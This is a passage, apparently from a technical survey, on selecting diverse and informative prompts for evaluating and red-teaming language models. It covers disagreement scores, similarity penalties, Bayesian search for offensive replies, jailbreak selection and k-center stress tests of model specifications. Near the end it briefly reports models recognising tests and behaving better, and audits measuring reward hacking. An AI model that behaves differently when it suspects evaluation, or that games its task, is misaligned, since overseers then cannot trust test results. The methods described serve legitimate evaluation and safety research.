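The penalty also applies only within one pair of chatbots. Feng and colleagues start with an empty set for each of the 28 pairs, so the rule can choose the same prompt for several pairs without penalty. The paper's second list of ten writing prompts selected with the penalty, apparently for a different pair, includes the same villanelle request. GPT-4-Turbo was in seven pairs, so its 70 writing prompts could include that request seven times. Anyone who wants to collect one model's failures would do better to keep a single set S across all its opponents.

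Most of the variety in the study came from a simpler choice by Feng and colleagues, who fixed four scenarios in advance and gave each the same number of comparisons. This ensured that coding faults would come up alongside writing faults, whatever the value of λ. The faults they list for GPT-4-Turbo include a program longer than the 15 lines allowed, an explanation of an algorithm without the code that readers wanted, and occasional "laziness", where it did not do what the user asked.

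The 2024 paper does not give that value or report any test of different weights. It also does not specify whether a prompt's similarity to a set is the highest, the average or the total of its similarities to the prompts in that set, a choice that changed the selection in the six-prompt example. Readers therefore cannot reproduce the selection or tell how close it came to the point where the penalty outweighs the disagreement score. The 2024 abstract describes the chosen prompts as "informative and diverse", while the abstract of the 2025 conference version describes them as "informative".

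### When different responses are not failures

Most of the writing prompts that the rule selected were open-ended requests, such as a short story or a holiday recipe. Two good responses can differ most easily on prompts like these. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that judges may declare a tie because both responses are good or because both are bad in different ways. Neither kind of tie helps much to rank the models, though a tie between bad responses reveals two failures.

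A failure that both chatbots share is harder to find. If they make the same mistake in the same words, the prompt gets the worst possible score because their responses don't differ. Adding more chatbots helps only if at least one of them answers differently. Disagreement is therefore a poor way to find weaknesses common to a whole generation of models. Changing λ doesn't correct this, because the penalty compares prompts only with other prompts.

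Embeddings may also miss small but important differences. Two solutions to a mathematics problem that differ only in the final number are worded almost identically, so their cosine similarity should be high even though one is wrong. The rule did select some problems on which the chatbots reasoned alike but calculated differently. On many of the other selected problems, they reasoned differently, which changes much more of the text.

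A defective prompt can also cause disagreement. One of the selected writing prompts asks for a story that begins with "the provided opening line", but doesn't provide one. One chatbot might invent a line while another asks for it, and we would learn little about their writing from the large difference between these responses. Selection probably didn't cause the defect, since a random sample from the same pool also included a defective prompt, which asked for "a detailed proposal" without stating a subject.

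The printed lists show no sign that the penalty favored strange prompts. The five prompts it added are ordinary requests. The most unusual prompt, which asks for sheet music for the Mongolian horsehead fiddle, already ranked in the top three on disagreement alone. But twenty prompts from one scenario are too few to show how often a penalty adds strange ones.

### How well the rankings held up

For mathematical reasoning, Feng and colleagues compared their ranking of seven chatbots with the chatbots' accuracy on GSM8K, the benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems from which they had built the pool. They did the same for the rankings produced by the two probability-based rules and by random selection. For each method, the table gives the rank correlation with GSM8K accuracy, calculated from the published ranks, and the gap between the highest and lowest Elo ratings.

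| Selection rule | Rank correlation with GSM8K accuracy | Gap in Elo rating, first to last |
|---|---|---|
| Response disagreement with penalty | 0.96 | 355 |
| KL divergence | 0.82 | 79 |
| Random | 0.79 | 81 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.68 | 71 |

The disagreement rule's only mistake was to reverse the two weakest chatbots, whose accuracies were 13.5 and 11.3 percent. Random selection put the second-best chatbot fifth. The much wider gap in ratings suggests that the selected problems produced more clear wins. Two good chatbots will often both solve a random grade-school problem, and a tie between equally rated models changes neither rating.

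With only seven chatbots, a few swapped places change the correlation a lot, and a different random sample could have done better or worse. The result is still good evidence that disagreement works as a usefulness score for ranking chatbots, at least where answers are right or wrong. It is not evidence that the penalty helps, because Feng and colleagues did not run the comparison without it (λ = 0).

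Their tests of the other settings have the same gap. They recalculated the ranking using only the first one to nine prompts per pair and compared it with the ranking from all ten. The rank correlation was above 0.95 in every scenario with more than five prompts, and the rankings were identical from eight onward. But the first eight prompts are part of the ten, so some agreement was inevitable. The test shows that adding the last two prompts did not change the order of the chatbots, but it doesn't show whether those prompts revealed a new type of failure.

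Feng and colleagues also replaced the OpenAI embeddings in the writing scenario with BERTScore, which compares texts through the embeddings of their individual words, and, separately, with similarity scores assigned by GPT-4. The ranking barely changed. BERTScore reversed the top two chatbots and GPT-4's scores reversed the fourth and fifth, and each pair was only one point apart. Since the same measure appears in both halves of the rule, each replacement must also have changed the balance that a given λ sets between disagreement and diversity. This hints that the ranking does not depend much on that balance.

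### Later methods without a similarity penalty

Others have since selected items for human evaluation without a penalty. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, looked for a subset of test items on which people would rank text-generating systems in the same order as on the full set. They assume that a subset's value is the sum of its items' values, so when every item costs the same to judge, the best subset is the K items with the highest values.

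Zouhar and colleagues concede that this assumption is generally false, since similar items may add little to one another. They kept it because it worked well in their experiments and preliminary attempts to model item diversity did not improve the results.

One of their usefulness scores closely resembles Feng and colleagues' disagreement score. It is high for items on which the systems' outputs differ from one another on average. They tested it on past machine translation contests that already had human judgments, using subsets of 5 to 50 percent of the items. In their main test, it reproduced the full ranking better than the other scores, which included the difficulty of the item and the spread in its automatic quality ratings. When they took equal numbers of items from each domain, such as news and chat, its accuracy was 92.9 percent, compared with 91.3 percent for random selection. The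 gain is small, but they estimate that their methods need only about 70 percent as many human judgments as random selection for the same result.

Feng and colleagues added a diversity term and were satisfied with it, while Zouhar and colleagues tried to account for diversity and saw no benefit. The two findings are compatible. Zouhar and colleagues wanted a correct ranking, and a second judgment on a similar item helps with that by averaging out some of the error in the first. It may add nothing for someone collecting failure types. Feng and colleagues also kept a much smaller share of the prompts, one in 3,000 for each pair, and a single cluster can fill a list that selective. Zouhar and colleagues kept at least one item in 20.

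Repeating a topic can still distort a ranking if that topic favors one model. If four of the ten prompts are about poetry, so are 40 percent of the comparisons between two chatbots, however often people actually use chatbots for poetry.

*Fewer Battles, More Gain* (2026) reduces the number of human comparisons in another way, by choosing which pairs of models to compare next. An evaluator could combine this with any rule for choosing prompts. Feng and colleagues suggest a simple version, which uses more prompts for closely matched chatbots and few or none when it is obvious which chatbot is better.

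In the closest successor to the chatbot study, Luo and colleagues, including Feng, compare reward models. These models predict which of two responses a person would prefer, and developers use them to train chatbots. The team took 1,000 prompts, collected five responses to each, and had ten reward models score them all. For each pair of reward models, they selected the ten cases in which the two models' scores differed most in how much they favored one response over another. This is a top-K rule with no diversity term.

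The resulting ranking changed little over five runs with different prompts and responses, while random selection gave much more variable rankings. Five cases per pair gave nearly the same order as 100, which is stronger evidence than the earlier test against ten. The judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed with a panel of three researchers on 94.5 percent of a sample. One reward model that ranked well on a standard benchmark came last, matching the judge's choice in only 25 percent of the disputed cases.

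These results suggest that a maximum discrepancy ranking does not need a similarity penalty, but they give less evidence about the range of failures the method finds. Luo and colleagues describe five disputed cases in detail, and in three of them some reward models preferred a short answer when the question needed a fuller one. When they trained a reward model further on 4,500 selected cases, its overall benchmark score rose from 56.8 to 59.9 percent, but its scores for focus and safety fell by 5.4 and 1.6 points. They attribute the losses to the small size and limited coverage of the selected cases. A similarity penalty might have widened that coverage, but they did not try one.

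## Searching for offensive outputs with a weight that adjusts itself

An evaluator can decide how varied the failures should be and let a program adjust λ to match, rather than choosing λ directly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*. Red teaming means searching for inputs that make a model behave harmfully. They tried to get as many offensive replies as possible from a chatbot within a fixed number of queries, while limiting how much the prompts behind those replies repeated one another.

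One pool held a million questions written by a language model, and others held tens of thousands of lines from dialogue datasets. Each query sent one prompt to the chatbot. A classifier trained to recognize offensive text then scored the exchange from −1 to 1, and any score above 0 counted as a failure. The usual budget of 20,000 queries covered 2 percent of the largest pool.

### How the search picks a prompt

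The usefulness score is a prediction that the program updates during the search. The program first runs 50 random queries, then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an untried prompt's score from the scores of tried prompts with similar embeddings. The predictions are less certain for prompts far from any already tried. The program refits the model after every batch of ten queries, so its scores do not become outdated as top-K scores do.

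The rule has the same form as before:

predicted failure score of x − λ · Self-BLEU(F ∪ {x})

where F is the set of prompts that have already caused failures. Self-BLEU measures shared wording. It builds on BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the words and short runs of words a text shares with reference texts. Lee and colleagues count single words and pairs. For a text at least as long as its one reference, BLEU is then

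100 · √(p₁ · p₂)

where p₁ is the share of its words that also occur in the reference and p₂ is the share of its word pairs that do. Self-BLEU scores every text in a set against all the others and averages the results, so a lower value means more varied wording.

The penalty compares a candidate only with prompts that caused failures, while Feng and colleagues penalize similarity to every chosen prompt. Similarity to harmless prompts therefore adds no penalty, however many have been tried. This suits the purpose, because harmless prompts aren't added to the list of failures, and the Gaussian process already predicts low scores for prompts near them. But the penalty has no effect until the search finds a failure. If 0.8 percent of the pool fails, 50 randomly chosen prompts will include no failures about two times in three.

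Besides the penalty, the way the program ranks and selects prompts also adds variety. It ranks them by expected improvement, the average amount by which a prompt's penalized score would exceed the best so far, given the uncertainty. If two prompts have the same predicted score, the one with the less certain prediction ranks higher, which favors unexplored parts of the pool. The program then picks ten of the 200 highest-ranked prompts with a determinant rule, which favors prompts that differ from one another. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also uses a Gaussian process to look for failures, but it gets variety from the process's uncertainty and from sampling a topic before generating each test.

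### How λ follows the target

The evaluator sets a target D for the Self-BLEU of the failures. After each batch, the program multiplies λ by 1.01 if Self-BLEU is above D and divides it by 1.01 if Self-BLEU is below D − 1. Between those limits it leaves λ alone. With the usual starting value of 0.3, a target of 51.5 and invented Self-BLEU values, the first four batches might go like this:

| Batch | Self-BLEU of failures so far | λ after the batch |
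|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0 | 0.3030 |
| 2 | 52.1 | 0.3060 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.3060 |
| 4 | 50.3 | 0.3030 |

This weight can rise again, unlike one that declines on a fixed schedule, but it moves slowly. Doubling λ takes 70 steps in the same direction, or 700 queries. If the right value were a hundred times the starting value, perhaps because the scores were on a different scale, the search would need 463 steps, or almost a quarter of its budget, to reach it. A bad starting value still wastes queries, but the program eventually corrects it, which it could not do with a fixed weight.

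For the version that selects from a dialogue pool, Lee and colleagues measured the Self-BLEU of failures found by random selection and set the target 0.1 below it. The target therefore requires failures to be at least as varied in wording as a random sample of the pool's failures. Self-BLEU tends to rise as a set grows, because each text has more references to match, so they measured it on random subsets of 100 failures. At a failure rate of 0.8 percent, an evaluator would need about 12,500 random queries to collect that many. For text continuation and image generation, they simply set the targets to 20 and 53, respectively.

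### More failures without more repetition

Most of the tests used BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot with three billion parameters. The table covers three of the pools and gives the percentage of 20,000 queries that produced a failure, with Self-BLEU in brackets.

| Pool | Random prompts | Most offensive prompts | Search with adjusted λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written by the model Bloom | 0.8 (51.6) | 7.8 (51.9) | 10.3 (50.8) |
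| ConvAI2 dialogues | 1.1 (34.6) | 4.8 (34.4) | 4.3 (33.7) |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2 (42.1) | 57.2 (40.6) | 50.2 (40.7) |

On the Bloom pool, the search found about 2,060 failures, compared with 160 for random selection, and the failures it found had slightly more varied wording. On the other two pools, the search also found more failures than random selection without more repetition, but the gains were smaller.

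The middle column shows results for a top-K rule with no diversity term. It ranks prompts by how offensive the prompts themselves are, which requires running the classifier, but not the chatbot, on the whole pool. On two of the three pools it found more failures than the search, and by Self-BLEU those failures were about as varied as random failures. Top-K selection therefore does not always produce repetitive wording.

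On a fourth pool, written by the model OPT-66B, the top-K rule reached a failure rate of 41.5 percent, but its Self-BLEU was 52.2, compared with 47.3 for random selection. The search reached a Self-BLEU of 44.3, three points below its target, but a failure rate of only 11.4 percent. It may have given up failures for more diversity than the target required, since λ falls by only 1 percent per batch. Lee and colleagues also ran a version that used each prompt's offensiveness as an extra input and took a looser target from the top-K list. It reached a failure rate of 52.5 percent with a Self-BLEU of 51.0. Because this version changed both the inputs and the target, we can't tell how much of the gain came from relaxing the target.

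They tested adjusting λ only on a version that also rewords prompts from the pool. They compared targets of 40 and 43 with eight fixed weights from 0 to 1. The adjusted runs met their targets and found failures at rates comparable to the fixed-weight runs. Adjusting λ therefore saves the evaluator from trying many weights, but there is no sign that it finds more failures than a well-chosen fixed weight. They report no run with λ = 0 for the version that only selects prompts, so the gains in the table could come mostly from the Gaussian process.

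The failure counts also depend on the classifier. Lee and colleagues asked people to judge 500 exchanges from the rewording version on ConvAI2. The classifier had flagged 224 of them, and people agreed on 131, or 58.5 percent. Agreement was lower for two older methods, at 38.2 and 28.1 percent. Still, a search guided by a classifier's score can fill its list with the classifier's mistakes, and a penalty on shared wording doesn't prevent this.

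Such a penalty may also favor odd phrasing, because unusual words rarely match earlier prompts. Lee and colleagues added a fluency term based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. On a pool of everyday conversations, with λ fixed at 0.3, a small weight on this term lowered the average perplexity of the prompts from 133 to 94 without reducing the failure rate or raising Self-BLEU. They don't report the perplexity of randomly chosen prompts, so it is unclear whether the penalty caused the higher figure. Either way, other evaluators could add the same term.

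The search also worked on two chatbots based on GPT-3.5. With 5,000 queries each, the failure rate rose from 35.5 to 76.3 percent on a deliberately sarcastic chatbot and from 10.7 to 40.4 percent on the other. All these models are old and far weaker than current ones. If a model fails on only one prompt in 100,000, there will be almost no failures for a Gaussian process to learn from or for the penalty to compare.

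### What can go wrong with a target

A diversity target such as "as varied as a random sample of failures" is easier to interpret than a weight such as λ = 0.3, and it keeps its meaning if someone rescales the scores. But a numerical target does not transfer between pools. Random failures had a Self-BLEU of 51.6 on the Bloom pool and 34.6 on ConvAI2, so a target of 45 would be strict for Bloom and trivial for ConvAI2.

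The target may also be unreachable. Suppose all the failing prompts in a pool have similar wording. Self-BLEU then stays above the target, and λ grows by 1 percent per batch until the program picks prompts mainly because they differ from the known failures. Most of those prompts don't fail, so they never enter F or lower its Self-BLEU, and λ keeps growing. Over the 1,995 batches in a budget of 20,000 queries, λ could grow by a factor of about 400 million. Evaluators should cap λ and treat a weight stuck at the cap as a sign that the target is too strict for the pool.

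A search can also meet the target by rewording prompts superficially. Suppose the reference is "what day comes after 28 February 2023". "What day comes after 30 April 2024" shares four of its seven words and three of its six word pairs with the reference, which gives a BLEU score of 53. "Which date follows the last of February 2023" shares two of its eight words and one of its seven pairs, for a score of 19. This last question asks the same thing as the reference, yet it gets a much smaller penalty than the April question. Self-BLEU cannot detect that all three questions might expose the same mistake with dates.

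### When similarity to past prompts stops mattering

Embeddings recognize some rewordings that Self-BLEU misses, but averaging their similarities works poorly in a long search. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, trained a language model to write red-teaming prompts. They examined an earlier method that rewards a prompt for having a low average similarity to all previous prompts. As with the average penalty in the six-prompt example, a near-duplicate barely changes the average once the set is large. After 10,000 prompts, repeating the latest one lowers its novelty reward by at most 2/10,001, or about 0.0002. A model that has found one unusual prompt can therefore repeat it thousands of times and still receive nearly the full reward.

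One remedy is to average over only the 16 most similar past prompts. After a prompt has been repeated 16 times, all 16 are copies of it and the reward is close to its minimum. In a comparison at equal success rates, this change raised an index of distinct wording from 0.90 to 0.96. A similar index for meaning rose only from 0.117 to 0.123, which is less than the variation between runs. The argument against averaging over the full history is stronger than this evidence, and the practice continues. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) penalizes both Self-BLEU and average similarity to all past successful prompts.

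Zhao and colleagues also reverse Lee and colleagues' arrangement. They set a target for the average harmfulness of the replies and maximize diversity, because they consider a reply scored 0.96 for harmfulness hardly a better find than one scored 0.83. The weight on harmfulness rises, up to a cap, when the replies fall short of the target and falls when they exceed it. Targets of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gave success rates of 48.5, 68.6 and 86.9 percent.

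The earlier method puts a fixed weight on harmfulness. When Zhao and colleagues moved from a small model to more robust Llama chat models, its success rate dropped sharply, while their own method stayed controllable. This is better evidence for self-adjusting weights than the test by Lee and colleagues, because the model under test changed and the fixed weight no longer suited it. The reversed arrangement also seems more natural for an evaluator who wants many types of failure, since a prompt only has to cause a failure clear enough to count.

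### Different prompts in the same category

A search can keep finding new prompts without finding new kinds of harm. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of training a model to write red-teaming prompts, including one with a novelty reward based on embeddings. They found that prompts could be far apart in cosine distance and still fall into a few harm categories. All six printed examples from the novelty method concern network security and belong to one category.

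They therefore propose a "categorical distance", which is 0 for two prompts in the same category and 1 for two prompts in different categories. Its average over a set is the share of pairs whose prompts are in different categories. Their own method periodically trains the tested model to refuse the prompts found so far, so that the search gains nothing by repeating them. This training applies the repair test that Li and colleagues describe. The method found prompts in 6 of 11 categories. An evaluator who has to report on an unmodified model could run the search on a copy and test the resulting prompts on the original.

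Categories can also make a test look broader than it is. One of the six examples from the new method asks for the treatment of choice for tetanus, and the classifier counts the answer as a failure under "specialized advice", though many people would not call it a failure.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, make coverage a constraint on the selection. They built a large pool of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get past a model's safety training, from 200 harmful requests. Coverage is the share of these requests with at least one prompt in the selection. They used four small models to choose 500 prompts from the pool, then tested the selection on ten other models. The table also gives the success rate and the share of requests that produced at least one failure, both averaged over the ten models.

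| Selection rule | Success rate (%) | Coverage (%) | Requests with a failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1 | 95 | 66.7 |
| Most successful prompts | 81.8 | 77.5 | 66.9 |
| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3 | 100 | 85.4 |
| One per request, then most successful | 80.3 | 100 | 81.0 |

Choosing the most successful prompts left out 45 of the 200 requests. It raised the success rate by almost 29 points over random selection but exposed failures on about the same number of requests. The last rule reserves 200 places, one for the best prompt on each request, and fills the other 300 by success alone. Its success rate was only 1.5 points lower than choosing purely by success, and it exposed failures on 14 percent more of the full list of requests. In a second experiment, with multi-turn conversations, the same rule did not lower the success rate, which was 78.1 percent against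 77.5.

This is the clearest measurement so far of what top-K selection misses. The remedy works without λ or embeddings, but it requires a list of requests in advance and cannot find a kind of harm that the list omits. One weakness in a model could also cause failures on many of the requests.

Full coverage also doesn't guarantee a failure on every request. Under the last rule, an average model produced no failure on 38 of the 200 requests, although each had at least one prompt in the test. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is stricter and counts a category as covered only when a prompt has exposed a failure in it. An evaluator can check this only after running the model, and if the model is safe, a category may never count as covered.

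## Stress-testing model specifications with deliberately unusual scenarios

A model specification sets out how a developer wants its models to behave, with principles such as assuming that users mean well and avoiding harm. Like a list of known harms, it covers only what its writers thought of, so some requests bring two principles into conflict and others fall under none. To find such requests, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, had language models write more than 410,000 scenarios, each a single user request. They then picked out those that twelve models handled most differently, and kept scenarios that resembled nothing else in the pool.

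### How far twelve models disagree

The study started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three models write requests in which the two values conflicted. The models also rewrote each request twice, once strongly favoring each value. In one scenario, a user has to address a company's board in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. A model has to choose between following the instruction and giving sound business advice.

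Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the scenarios. For each of the two values in a scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote seven strategies for answering, numbered from 0 (extremely opposed to the value) to 6 (extremely in favor), and an automated judge matched each response to one of them. The standard deviation of the models' positions measures how widely they spread on each value, and the higher of the two standard deviations is the scenario's disagreement score.

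The threshold for high disagreement is a standard deviation of 1.5. A standard deviation cannot exceed half the gap between the highest and lowest positions, so any scenario that passes has at least two models 3 or more points apart. Six models at 1 and six at 4 give exactly 1.5, but if eleven models agree and one differs from them by 5 points, the score is only 1.38. The threshold favors scenarios that split the group over those where a single model differs from the rest, and Zhang and colleagues searched for the latter separately.

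### Multiplying by distance instead of subtracting similarity

To remove near-duplicates, they used a weighted form of k-center selection. Plain k-center selection chooses a set of prompts, called centers, to minimize the greatest distance from any prompt in the pool to its nearest center. Sener and Savarese (2017) used it to choose images for labeling in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They cite a standard guarantee that the greedy form, which always adds the prompt farthest from its nearest center, keeps the greatest distance to at most twice the smallest achievable.

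The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best k centers leave every prompt within a distance r of a center. If k greedy picks left some prompt more than 2r from every pick, that prompt and the k picks would make k + 1 prompts, all more than 2r apart. But with only k centers, at least two of those prompts must be within r of the same center, and therefore at most 2r apart.

Suppose the set holds one scenario and three candidates remain. The weighted form multiplies each candidate's distance from that scenario by the candidate's disagreement score. For embeddings of length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2 · cosine similarity).

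| Candidate | Disagreement | Similarity to chosen scenario | Distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a near-copy | 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| B, a new topic | 1.8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| X, garbled text | 0.4 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.57 |

The product selects B. Subtracting a penalty instead gives adjusted scores of 2.4 − 0.92λ for A, 1.8 − 0.5λ for B and 0.4 for X. This method selects A if λ is below 1.43, B if λ is between 1.43 and 2.8, and X if λ is above 2.8.

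Like the determinant rule, the product needs no λ and gives a score of zero to an exact copy of a chosen scenario and to a strange one on which all the models agree. Doubling every disagreement score does not change the order.

The rule still trades off disagreement against distance, and because it multiplies them, it gives their logarithms equal weight. Raising the distance to a power would change that, and in this example any power above about 4.3 would select X. Strange text can also split the models, for instance if some guess at its meaning and others ask for clarification, and X would win on the plain product if its disagreement score were above 1.27. Among scenarios that pass the threshold of 1.5, the highest possible disagreement score is 3, so a scenario that barely passes beats the most disputed one possible if it is more than twice as far from the chosen set.

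Zhang and colleagues used a distance threshold to decide when to stop selecting, rather than a fixed number of scenarios. They stopped the unweighted version when the next pick was within 0.4 of a scenario already chosen, which left about 300,000 scenarios. They stopped the weighted version at a weighted distance of 0.8, which equals an unweighted distance of 0.4 for a scenario with a disagreement score of 2.

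They chose 0.4 by comparing pairs of scenarios at various distances. In their example pair at 0.4, both scenarios involve a parent of two young children who is considering a startup job with 70-to-80-hour weeks and remembers a father who was always at work. Many readers would call these the same scenario. The appendix also uses the same pair of questions about crime statistics as its example for both 0.3 and 0.5, so the examples give only a rough idea of what a distance means.

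The threshold and the weighted selection left 43,960 scenarios with high disagreement among all twelve models, about a ninth of the pool. When selecting this many scenarios, k-center mainly removes duplicates, and the outliers it includes are mixed with tens of thousands of ordinary scenarios. An evaluator who used it to choose only 20 prompts would get a larger share of outliers, because the greedy version picks the most isolated prompts early.

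### The case for including outliers

Zhang and colleagues chose k-center over k-means clustering and facility location because it always includes scenarios unlike all others. A rule based on average distance can leave out one isolated scenario among 410,000, since covering it barely changes the average.

Developers hear about the flaws that common requests expose because many users run into them. The remaining gaps in a specification are more likely to be in situations that nobody considered, which are usually rare. Rare situations still matter in a large service. If it handles a billion requests a day, something that happens once in ten million requests happens 100 times a day. A contradiction between two principles is also a flaw in the specification no matter which scenario reveals it, so scenarios for testing a specification can be less likely than scenarios for measuring how often a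 model fails.

Sener and Savarese assume that a model's error changes gradually with distance and that the model makes no errors on the chosen examples. Its average error on the whole pool then has an upper limit that depends on the greatest distance from any example to its nearest center. Labeling another example lowers that limit only if it shortens this distance. In their experiments on three image datasets, k-center selection did better than random selection and a method that picks the centers of clusters. They believe the clustering method did badly because it "fails to sample the tails" of the data.

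Unusual prompts can also expose failures that common ones miss. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for kinds of ordinary-looking requests that make models break a set of 12 principles. They found that a question about future technology was far more likely to get a reply about AI supremacy if it was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. Such a question would be an outlier in a mostly English pool, and a filter for uncommon languages would remove it.

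### Five OpenAI models and their own specification

To check whether disagreement points to flaws in a specification, three judge models compared the responses of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published specification. The responses covered 1,000 scenarios from each of three groups. A response failed if most of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Scenarios | At least one model fails (%) | All five fail (%) |
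|---|---|---|
| Random, from the whole pool | 23.9 | 1.1 |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7 | 3.6 |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1 | 5.1 |

If five models respond differently and the judges reject every response, the specification may allow no acceptable answer. The rise from 1.1 to 5.1 percent is therefore good evidence that disagreement helps find flaws. Within the OpenAI group, the share rose from 0.7 percent at the lowest levels of disagreement to 9.7 percent at the highest.

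None of this tests diversity, because Zhang and colleagues did not check a group of scenarios selected for disagreement alone, without k-center selection. The contribution of the outliers is therefore unknown. They also did not count distinct flaws. They describe frequent tension between the instruction to assume good intentions and the restrictions on risky information, and scenarios on unrelated topics could all involve that same conflict.

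The percentages also depend on the judges. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of responses. At the highest levels of disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7 percent of scenarios, but that share would have been 49.4 percent if one judge's objection had been enough to fail a response.

### When the farthest prompt is a broken one

Distance does not measure how common or sensible a prompt is. Prompts that are garbled, written in a language rare in the pool, filed in the wrong dataset or built around a contrived situation can all lie far from everything else. *Greedy Strategy Works for k-Center Clustering with Outliers and Coreset Construction* (2019) says the point the greedy rule picks is "very likely to be an outlier" and warns that the result can be arbitrarily bad.

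Sener and Savarese recognized this weakness, so their full method can leave up to one point in 10,000 uncovered, or one prompt in a pool of 10,000. It did slightly better than the greedy rule, but it also solves the k-center problem more exactly, so it's unclear how much the allowance for outliers helped.

Jifan Zhang, lead author on the stress test, had co-written a paper on choosing training prompts a few months earlier. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues, 2025) treats k-center's tendency to select "remote singular examples" as a defect. The two papers select prompts for different purposes. An odd training example uses up budget that could have gone to teaching the model something common, while an odd scenario might reveal a gap in a specification.

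The most thorough study of how outliers harm example selection comes from visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight ways of choosing training examples, including k-center selection, on four datasets. They generally did no better than random choice because they kept picking questions the models could not learn to answer. Such questions made up 25 to 30 percent of the data. K-center selection picked them because they looked different from the examples already chosen. The models learned little from them, so similar questions still looked different and were picked too. When the researchers removed half the pool, mostly such questions, the selection methods needed only a third to a half as many examples as random choice.

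Karamcheti and colleagues removed two kinds of troublesome question because both were useless for training, but an evaluator should not simply do the same. Some questions asked the model to read a word on a car, which models of the time could not do, and an evaluation should find that type of failure. Others asked what was on a shelf that held several things, so they had no single right answer. Karamcheti and colleagues call both kinds "collective outliers" because they form groups, so a rule that removes only isolated points would miss the defective questions.

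Later work on training data found a similar problem. *CaliMem* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in biological datasets, selecting for coverage without first filtering out unreliable examples oversamples sparse and noisy regions. *DIVE* (2025), which selects a model's own responses for further training, found that selecting for diversity alone could lower accuracy, and attributes this to the rule picking low-quality outliers.

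Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the 43,960 scenarios are defective or implausible. Pairing values at random makes contrived situations likely, since most of the 5.5 million possible pairs may never conflict in a real conversation. One published scenario asks the chatbot to explain "your bank's" algorithm for approving loans, as if the chatbot were a bank. Two judges then disagreed about whether the response needed a financial disclaimer. That is a reasonable question about the specification, but the scenario is an odd way to raise it. In a blog summary of the study, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic scenarios may introduce bias.

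Strange prompts can also change the behavior under test. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion of being tested in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares simulated ordinary use with traditional evaluations, whose prompts are often chosen to be difficult, severe or adversarial. In the simulation, unlike in the traditional evaluations, models recognized a test about as rarely as in real use. OpenAI has also used these simulations of ordinary use to find problems that its traditional evaluations missed.

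The distortion is not inevitable. In a study of Petri, a program that audits models automatically, Anthropic fellows gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. In tests for reward hacking, where a model games its task instead of doing it, audits then won 32.8 percent of realism comparisons, up from 4.6 percent. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

### Telling rare prompts from defective ones

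Embedding distance alone cannot separate rare but real prompts from broken ones, because both are far from everything else. Before selecting for diversity, DIVE uses embeddings to remove extreme outliers, but this kind of filter would discard a sensible, unusual prompt as readily as a garbled one. A person or a model has to read the text to tell them apart.

A common approach is to filter first and then select for diversity. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a typical design that filters by one criterion, such as quality, and then by another, such as diversity. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) applies this order to tests for computer programs, discarding inputs that break the rules of the problem before selecting a varied set from the rest.

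A filter can be designed to avoid keeping bad items or to avoid rejecting good ones. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) uses a checker that flags every evaluation prompt that might be flawed, even though this produces false alarms. That suits a benchmark whose prompts are easy to replace. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) takes the opposite approach when screening responses. Its judge rejects nonsense and text too garbled to interpret, but has to accept clumsy or bland writing, and can choose "not sure" because a wrong rejection "deletes real data". An evaluator looking for rare failures would do better with the second approach.

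Filtering out garbled prompts reduces the number a reviewer has to read, but it can also remove sensible ones. Suppose a pool contains 200 garbled prompts and 50 rare but sensible ones, all equally isolated. Four out of five picks from this group will be garbled, so a reviewer has to read about 100 prompts to find 20 sensible ones. If a filter removes 95 percent of the garbled prompts and, by mistake, 30 percent of the sensible ones, 10 garbled and 35 sensible prompts remain, and the reviewer has to read only about 26. But the benchmark will miss any failure that only the 15 lost sensible prompts would have exposed. To recover them, someone would have to read the 205 prompts that the filter removed from this group.

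Different tests may need different standards of validity. For most reworded questions, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) checks that the meaning is unchanged. For tests of whether a model recognizes the limits of its knowledge, the paper checks that the question has become impossible to answer. A single filter for all questions might reject the unanswerable ones as defective.

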